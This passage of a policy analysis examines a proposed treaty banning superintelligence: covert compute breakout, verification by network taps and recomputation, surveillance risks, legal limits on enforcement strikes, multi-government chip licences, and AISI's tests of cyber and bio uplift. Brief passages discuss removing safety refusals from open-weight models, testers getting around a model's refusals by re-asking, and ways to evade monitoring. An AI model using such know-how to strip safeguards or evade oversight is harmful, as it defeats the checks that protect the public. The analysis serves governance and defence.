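A much smaller project is enough to test this claim. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2026, in 116 days. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* gives the H100's performance as about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, which implies a price of about $4.5 billion for the cluster. Dozens of states could afford that. If this project would still need a decade to reach superintelligence, then superintelligence must lie very far above the cap.

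How far a cheat can get also depends on algorithms. In one year the cluster performs about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a cheat who waits *t* years and then trains for *d* years gets the equivalent of 3.2 × 10²⁷ × *d* × *g*ᵗ operations with today's algorithms. The fastest way to reach a large target is to wait and then train for 1/ln *g* years, which is about eleven months if efficiency triples each year. The table shows the shortest total time, including the wait.

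| Computing needed for superintelligence, with today's algorithms | No algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days | 116 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 32 years | 8.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 317 years | 14 years | 6.2 years |

The covert project would need ten years only if superintelligence took at least 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with algorithms improving slowly, or about 6 × 10³¹ with algorithms improving threefold a year. Nobody knows the true figure. The calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a large training run, which use a great deal of computing, and the failure of hidden chips over the years, which would be hard to replace. Both would make the project take longer. But it could save years by stealing a model that legal companies had already trained,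 and under Plan A there would be expert-level models to steal.

So the decade depends on a guess about how hard superintelligence is to build, as well as on finding 98.5% of the chips. A treaty that relied on that guess would need a way to detect if it was wrong.

### Checking what the chips compute

Even an inspector standing next to a chip can't tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors constant physical access at first and later relying on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. Much of the recent research looks for ways to monitor the cables instead, so that verification doesn't depend on trusted chips.

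One method relies on training sending far more data between chips than answering users does. Chips that train a model together keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, while a chip that answers users mostly sends text. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of corrections at one byte each is a terabyte. If inspectors limit each rack (a cabinet of chips) to 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, sending that set takes 28 hours instead of the few seconds between exchanges in ordinary training. Developers can compress the corrections and send them less often, but nobody has shown how much of the lost speed this would recover across thousands of racks.

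Another method is to rerun a sample of the data centre's work. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices called network taps record the traffic. The data centre can commit to these records in advance by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which doesn't reveal the contents but stops matching if anyone changes them. Inspectors later pick records at random, and a computer cut off from all networks repeats the calculations. If the data centre claims to have run an approved model on a question, running that model on the same question should give the recorded answer.

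Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the recorded work. If 5,000 records are false and inspectors check one record in a thousand, chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The owner of the data centre will worry that inspectors will steal its models or read its customers' messages. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the isolated computer release only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on, such as "matches" or "doesn't match". The inspectors must be able to trust the answer, and the owner must be able to trust that nothing else gets out. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of showing that a statement is true without revealing why, would remove the need for such a computer. But it can currently take over a million times as much computing as the calculation it proves.

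Some of the monitoring is cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the upfront cost of taps on a data centre's external connections at less than 0.01% of the centre's cost. Taps on the internal network, where chips exchange corrections to the model during training, have to handle far more data and would probably be introduced in stages. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that repeats calculations on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. Regularly wiping a rack's memory is also useful because it prevents a half-trained model from building up there. In an early test, a wipe took about a day and apparently left more than 100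 terabytes untouched.

Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the necessary technology was one to two years away. That may be right for a first version in a cooperative data centre. A system that two hostile governments both trust, and that works across thousands of racks and against expert attackers, is harder to build, and the people developing the technology have an incentive to give short estimates. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, still list verification among the technologies that the US government should speed up. Some uses of AI may remain impossible to verify for political reasons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects it to be very difficult to verify mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where an inspection could reveal military secrets. If a treaty began tomorrow, it would have to rely on counting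 chips, watching construction sites and posting people in data centres.

### Forbidden research, and the Soviet precedent

Instruments can't detect ideas, so Scher and colleagues would enforce their ban on research through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Their one technical check relies on the fact that researchers have to test new methods on chips. Inspectors who review medium-sized training runs would look for techniques that aren't on the approved list, as evidence that someone has done forbidden research. This check would miss a team that tested its ideas on fewer than 16 H100s.

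The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against relying on a treaty without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed at once. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which became the centre of a secret weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later put the workforce in the tens of thousands.

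In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some prominent Western scientists still found the official story plausible in the late 1980s. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

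Inspections help, but slowly. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had unusually broad rights in Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions, yet it took them until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. No treaty between equals would give inspectors as much freedom, least of all in the United States or China.

AI chips are easier to police than germs. They come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity, and anyone who wants to build a large model needs thousands of them, while a biologist can grow a weapon from a small sample. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because it needs only trained people and modest equipment, and most of the work looks the same whether or not it is legal. If a state could keep tens of thousands of people quiet about anthrax for fifteen years, it could probably keep a few hundred quiet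 about algorithms. A treaty that depends on the research ban alone is therefore dangerous. It also needs a reliable count of chips, which makes a hidden discovery less useful.

### Who would be watched

Under MIRI's draft, surveillance would fall first on people who own or run data centres and on the thousands or tens of thousands able to advance frontier AI. Almost everyone else could keep using existing AI without registering. Scher and colleagues want the checks on researchers to be non-invasive. But the checks include intelligence gathering, and researchers who know that governments may be watching and that colleagues have reason to report them will be careful about what they discuss. Students also join this group of researchers every year, so somebody has to decide when a person has learned enough to go on the list.

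*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes that rules like these lead to tyranny. Plan A would make chip factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections. Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, which annoy doctors, patients and pharmacists but which no one thinks have created a police state. He guesses that chipmaking would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. He considers this a real loss of freedom, though enforcing it would not require searching home computers.

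The comparison is fair for companies that register but doesn't cover those that hide chips. Alexander himself notes that cocaine prohibition led to no-knock raids and street searches. Looking for the last 1.5% of chips could resemble drug policing more than pharmacy inspection. There would at least be fewer suspects, since few people can afford thousands of AI chips.

How many people come under suspicion depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no one could do in secret. If the total amount of consumer hardware about doubled, as it would in the mid-2030s at current rates, the plan would tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI. Better algorithms could bring the problem forward. If they became three times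 as efficient each year, the share of machines needed would fall from 5 to 10% to roughly 0.1% in four years. That is still millions of machines, but criminals have secretly taken control of millions of computers before. As the necessary hardware shrinks, inspectors would have to move from data centres to university laboratories and then to people with powerful PCs.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how far surveillance might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have banned the ingredients. Among billions of people, a few would have used the bomb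 whatever the punishment, and one person could have destroyed a city. The only way left to prevent this would have been to catch people before they acted, and since nobody would have known in advance who they were, the authorities would have had to watch everyone.

Bostrom sketches a system in which each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of bomb-making, and officials check anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building it now. He argues that if a technology makes mass destruction easy, a civilisation without very effective policing and some form of global governance will probably not survive. He thinks this gives some reason to develop the capacity for both in advance, and he accepts that the same capacity could serve a despot.

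AI chips don't meet his conditions today because the ingredients are rare and expensive. They would come closer if a dangerous model could run on hardware that anyone owns.

Some critics doubt that the surveillance would work. In 2006 the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued against searching everyone's data for terrorists, because false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose software watches eight billion people, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. If it catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, it also flags about 800,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 800 is guilty. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a false alarm need only lead to a quick check, and that 800,000 checks are worth doing if one missed attacker could destroy a city. That is right as long as the officials are honest and the checks stay quick.

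The economist Robin Hanson, in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), worries that if a single authority has the power to stop anyone anywhere, its mistakes will affect everyone. In a divided world, other governments can carry on after one makes a disastrous mistake. Bostrom's hypothesis also doesn't include an estimate of how likely a black ball is. Someone who thinks it improbable would be accepting a definite loss of privacy, and a larger risk of despotism, as insurance against a danger that may not exist. A chip treaty can best avoid this choice by slowing the fall in the amount of hardware a dangerous model needs. A research ban would intrude on a few thousand people, but by slowing that fall it could protect everyone else's privacy.

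### Safeguards, with and without courts

Scher and colleagues say that narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. Independent courts, published audits and technical checks that reveal only whether someone broke a rule would also help. Most of these safeguards depend on governments obeying their own laws.

Even independent courts can act slowly. From 2006 a secret American court allowed the National Security Agency to collect the phone records of millions of people. The public found out in 2013 because Edward Snowden leaked the order. In 2015, nine years after the secret court first approved the collection, an appeals court ruled it unlawful and Congress ended it.

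In a state without independent courts, the technical checks would survive best, since they don't depend on that state's goodwill. Foreign inspectors would want to be sure that the equipment reports accurately and would notice if somebody replaced it. But these checks mainly keep secrets from the foreign inspectors and give citizens little protection from their own government. Under the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the data centre keeps readable records for as long as inspectors might ask for them. Those records could include people's conversations with AI systems, and the local police could demand them. Plan A proposes that consumer AI services retain no data, which is hard to combine with checks that repeat old calculations. A treaty could reduce this risk by having inspectors pick their samples within days and the data centre delete everything else, as long as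 the foreign inspectors can confirm the deletion.

Legal limits on enforcement powers would mostly exist only on paper. A treaty can restrict what foreign inspectors do, because the host government will want to enforce those restrictions, but it can't easily restrict what that government does to its own researchers in the name of compliance. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist could accuse him of prohibited research, and no judge would ask for evidence. Other parties might not object, because from abroad the case would look like strict enforcement of the treaty.

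Audits could survive if foreign inspectors wrote them and published them outside the country. They would be useful to the other parties and to exiles, but less useful to citizens who can't read them. An audit by the government's own agency would be of very little use.

Whistleblower programmes would do worst, because a government would regard an engineer who reports a secret project to a foreign inspector as a spy. Interviews have the same weakness if officials sit in the room or the researcher's family stays behind. The other parties could offer asylum to informants and their relatives. The West learned about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, in roughly this way, but only about sixteen years after it began. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore be lopsided, because China could learn a good deal about American cheating from newspapers, lawsuits and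 disgruntled employees, while the United States would have to rely on spies, defectors and chip counts. This gives American negotiators a reason to insist on physical inspection of hardware and to put little weight on promises about research.

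## Enforcing the treaty against states that cheat or stay outside

When inspectors find a hidden cluster, somebody has to make its owner stop, but the owner may be a government that never joined the treaty and so has no duties under it. Most treaties can still work when some states stay outside. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept the number of nuclear states fairly low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can succeed despite a few holdouts because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released. According to Earth.Org's article *Lessons for COP30*, the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

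A ban on superintelligence has no such margin if its advocates are right, because a single system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

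MIRI's draft treaty can't impose duties on non-members, so it requires members to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in other countries. An earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would normally bar members from selling non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them. Members would also need the treaty agency's authorisation to sell them ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Chipmakers introduced that process around 2011, so the rule would affect phones and cars, and staying outside the treaty would hurt even a country with no interest in AI. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on holdouts by banning its members from trading the controlled gases with non-members.

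A government could understand the argument for banning superintelligence, put the risk at 2%, and decide to build it anyway. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that any country that understood the threat would want to sign and help with enforcement. It points out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons illegally, has not used them. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which destroys a city only if somebody uses it, a superintelligence might escape control as soon as it exists.

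### From an inquiry to an airstrike

Under the draft, any member can raise a concern about another, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. If the complaining state isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, for a short-notice inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions."

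The forceful measures open to members include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. To use them, a member needs credible evidence that a state or group is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, harm civilians as little as practical, and not be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

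A member can act without waiting for the Council's recommendation, because the Council reviews each action only afterwards. The trigger is also very low, since any unauthorised training run above the 10²⁴ FLOP cap counts as an attempt at superintelligence. A cluster of 116 H100s, costing about $3.6 million at 2025 prices, would reach the cap in 100 days. A university could therefore give other states formal grounds to act against its country. The proportionality rule should prevent anyone from bombing the university, but a better text would reserve force for much larger projects.

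Sanctions work slowly. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and the deal that limited the programme came in 2015. A large hidden training run could be over in months, so denying chips to a state before it has a project would do more than freezing its assets afterwards. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, Vöneky, an international lawyer in Freiburg, suggests fines and liability rules for cross-border damage. Such rules could discipline companies and deter lesser harms, but liability won't deter someone who thinks success would put them beyond any court's reach.

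### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can protect itself or an ally by vetoing the resolution. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and adds that defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive because the threat is so large and fast.

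Most international lawyers accept that a state may strike first when there is clear evidence of an approaching attack. Where weapons of mass destruction are involved, a minority would go further and allow a strike in the last period when it could still work. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, rejects this in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), because it would make self-defence much the same as preventive war. An AI project is even further from an armed attack than a nuclear programme, because its owners may intend no harm and other states fear an accident.

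On the opposing view, the Charter can't require a state to wait for its own destruction. JIJ's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), an advocacy paper defending the American and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026, cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court recognised every state's right to survival and declined to decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when survival was at stake. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use in self-defence, and it didn't extend the right to dangers that may arise years later.

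The parties also cannot write a wider right to use force into their treaty. Lawyers widely regard the prohibition on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that any treaty conflicting with it is void. Gill points out that nearly all states would have to accept a new exception. Members could consent to force on their own territory, although it is disputed whether consent given years earlier still counts once the government objects. Non-members have given no consent, so Article XII, the draft's article on Protective Actions, is hardest to justify legally against the states that sanctions and inspections are least able to reach.

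Some unlawful uses of force have escaped serious condemnation. Gill mentions the naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. He would tolerate such action only if there is virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement and the force goes no further than the emergency requires. The prohibition on force may also be changing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026) reports that a panel in October debated this and discussed the risk of stretching self-defence to cover perceived future threats.

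Lawyers who object to preventive strikes may still support an AI treaty. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Vöneky thinks lawyers could turn almost any agreed limit into rules with few loopholes, but that the political will is missing. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable*, sees the new channel between Washington and Beijing as a way to keep incidents from escalating. In the meantime, the channel would at least give a suspected government a chance to explain before a strike.

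### Do treaties work?

The best general evidence is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the ten-year project searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies, only 82 of which reported enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*.

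*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security had no measurable overall effect, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

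Of the four design features the team compared in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This raises a concern about MIRI's draft, which is mostly oversight. But inspectors in an arms treaty, unlike a human rights committee, are there to warn the other parties in time to respond, so their value depends on whether those parties act.

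These results may not apply directly to a ban on superintelligence. The review left out agreements between two countries, which excluded the American-Soviet arms treaties that are MIRI's closest precedents. It also combined very different outcomes by converting them to Z-statistics, which measure how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. States also choose which treaties to join, and those that accept penalties may have meant to comply anyway. A 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this kind of selection and found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. So "no measurable effect" for security treaties as a group doesn't mean that none of them works.

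The review's evidence on enforcement is about penalties and expulsion, so it gives some support to sanctions and none to airstrikes. Trade penalties also work under easier conditions than an AI treaty would face. If a country raises a forbidden tariff, its partners can retaliate until it gives in, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable.

The review's findings support MIRI's plan to have two governments write the rules before others join. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because every extra participant wants a provision weakened. The timing of the effects is less encouraging for a ban meant to last decades. Effects were largest when studies measured them from signing. Hoffman reports much smaller effects after ratification and none after treaties came into force. Much of what treaties achieve may come from political attention, which fades over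 time.

### Making violations hard in advance

Penalties come after a violation, which may be too late if the violation produces superintelligence. A treaty can also make cheating physically difficult by lengthening breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build what the treaty forbids after it starts to cheat or leaves. Scher and colleagues think that getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, the most drastic option, could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI.

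Chips that run only with several states' permission would be a compromise. Each chip would store the public keys of, say, five governments and work only while it held a licence digitally signed by enough of them. The licence would expire after a set time, so the chip would stop by itself if the governments didn't renew it. This would avoid relying on an "off" signal, which a cheating state could block.

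The main choice is how many of the five must sign. The last column below uses an invented assumption that each government, independently of the others, has a 5% chance in any year of refusing for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Signatures needed | Governments that can stop the chips together | Accomplices a cheating government needs | Yearly chance of a shutdown unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 | 23% |
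| 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% |

Cheating is hardest if all five governments must sign, but then any one of them can refuse and switch off chips that another country's hospitals and banks rely on. Requiring only three signatures, as in the last row, avoids that, but three allies could then license their own violation and the two honest governments couldn't stop them. Allies are likely to refuse together, so the chance of a political shutdown in the lower rows is higher than the table shows.

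Shorter licences also limit how much computation a government can run on a data centre it seizes. If it seizes one with 100,000 H100s just after renewal, a 30-day licence leaves time for about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A one-day licence cuts this to less than 10²⁵, which is still above MIRI's cap but around a hundredth of the largest runs of 2026.

Some advocates of mutual deterrence would add switches that let several states disable a data centre, and would keep most advanced chips in a few secure facilities. But the host government controls the building, and given time, its engineers could disconnect a switch or try to break the locks on the chips. Most chips already in use have no such locks, and a country with its own chip factories can make more without them. Shared off-switches would therefore mainly give other governments time to react. They would also tempt hackers, since one successful attack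 could stop much of the world's AI.

### A right to strike, tested on Iran

A treaty that allowed enforcement by strikes could give powerful states a pretext to cripple rivals, and a strike meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) argues that superintelligence would be dangerous partly because it would emerge in a world where war is still normal. On that view, a treaty that made attacks more acceptable would add to the danger.

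MIRI replies that governments that take the threat seriously may attack regardless of what the treaty says, so the draft offers them alternatives to attacking and sets limits on attacks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival project that threatened their survival. Scher and colleagues add that a would-be violator is easier to deter if it knows exactly what will provoke an attack.

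MIRI is right that states take military action without a treaty's permission. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. No treaty authorized these attacks, or Israel's earlier strikes that destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

There is less evidence that rules restrain them. The Charter didn't prevent the attack, and the campaign would also have broken several of Article XII's conditions. Gill notes that it began during negotiations, and that the attackers also targeted military leaders and nuclear scientists and implicitly threatened regime change. Under Article XII, other members could have condemned all this as a violation, but the United States could have vetoed any penalty in the Council.

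The bombing didn't settle the dispute with Iran, which suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors within weeks. The United States and Israel attacked again the following February. After the strike on Osirak, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq began a secret nuclear weapons programme with far more determination than before. The strike on Syria had a better outcome, since no war followed and Syria didn't rebuild, but the target was a single building that neither government wanted to talk about.

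Data centres are easier to hit than a plant inside a mountain, but a strike on them is harder to time. An attacker has to strike before training ends, because the owners can copy a finished model to a disk and carry it away. The attacker must often rely on uncertain intelligence, which can be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

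The threat would also fall mainly on weaker states. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it, and nobody has bombed North Korea since it acquired its own. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to bomb the other's data centres over a disputed training run. To restrain those two, a treaty has to rely much more on inspections, locked chips and each side's knowledge that if it races, the other will too.

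Since states will use force without permission, Article XII mainly protects them from the consequences. It could keep its restraints but make that protection conditional. Members' promise not to retaliate would apply only if an independent technical body confirmed the evidence, before the strike if there was time and otherwise soon after. A government could still act alone, but if its evidence proved wrong, it would face the sanctions and reprisals that the current draft rules out.

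## Preventing grave misuse of AI that is already allowed

Even a fully effective ban on superintelligence might not stop someone from using an existing model to attack a country's hospitals. MIRI's draft caps training but lets people keep running the models they have. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* explains that once the parameters are published, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model.

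The limits in MIRI's draft barely affect such misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount at which the draft's monitoring begins. Running the model can also go unmonitored, because the draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each.

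The draft by Scher and colleagues can omit controls on how AI is used only if states stop before anyone trains an AI that people could use to cause a catastrophe just by running it. That condition is becoming harder to count on for cyberattacks.

### Where "grave" begins

The treaty needs a narrow definition of grave misuse, because covering every AI-assisted fraud would require a world police force. California's AI safety law of 2025 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. This is a sensible trigger for a company's duties, but a national government can handle many such incidents alone. Other states have a stronger claim to be involved if the harm crosses borders or can't be reversed. Since every death is irreversible, a more useful test than reversibility is whether the harm keeps growing after the authorities have noticed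 it.

One workable rule would apply California's figures to harm that crosses borders or keeps growing, and a higher threshold of 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage to any other harm. Negotiators could choose other numbers. The table applies the rule to two past attacks and three hypothetical ones.

| Case | Scale | Crosses borders or keeps growing? | Grave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware closes one city's hospitals (invented) | 20 deaths, $200 million | No | No |
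| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 people ill | No, anthrax hardly ever passes between people | No |
| NotPetya computer worm, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes, it spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide | Yes |
| Winter blackout in one country (invented) | 3,000 deaths | No | Yes |
| Engineered contagious virus (invented) | Possibly millions of deaths | Both | Yes |

States already accept a rule of this kind for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is serious and whether it may spread abroad, and notifies the World Health Organization if the answer to any two is yes. Under an AI treaty, governments would also have to act before an attack, so officials would have to judge whether a model makes a grave event much more likely than existing tools do.

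### Attacks on computer networks

The best public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, often before release. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to break in. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's full attack simulations.

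That network was weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a route through it. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has stronger defences and no such route. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain the credentials of the research section's administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

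The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no security team was there to respond. An important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who wrote *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

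OpenAI had reached a similar judgement before this test. On 1 September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In the framework's 2025 version, this level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The label is more credible than a marketing claim because it led OpenAI to restrict the model and AISI's results support it.

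Even so, causing mass death takes much more than an administrator's password, which lets an attacker steal or encrypt a company's files. To cause a deadly blackout, an attacker would also need to understand the machinery behind the network and get around its physical safety systems. Zero Energy didn't test either step. Governments already face less severe attacks, and The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attackers recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.

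### Help with biological weapons

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) finds that AI models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and now outperform them by up to 60%. The models are also better than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. These results don't show that a person using a model can carry out such procedures.

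Hong and colleagues tested that in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 novices either the AI models of the time or only the internet, and set them laboratory tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The whole sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not significant. The group with AI did better at growing cells, by 69% to 55%, but that difference fell just short of significance.

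The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, since hardly any of them could do the work even with help. But with about 76 people in each group and so few successes, the trial had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate.

The developers' later judgements concern newer models and, in part, different people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because novices mostly lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, while a funded team of trained biologists may be held up by the kind of troubleshooting at which models beat experts. But Anthropic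 was assessing its own product, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

### How long before anyone can download it

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs equally well. It ran several models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its longer ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the ranges. Most leading open-weight models in 2025 trailed by six to ten months. The institute thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking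 again.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average in general capability, and the Trends Report gave four to eight months, based on external data. In July 2026, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest closed models on cyber tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

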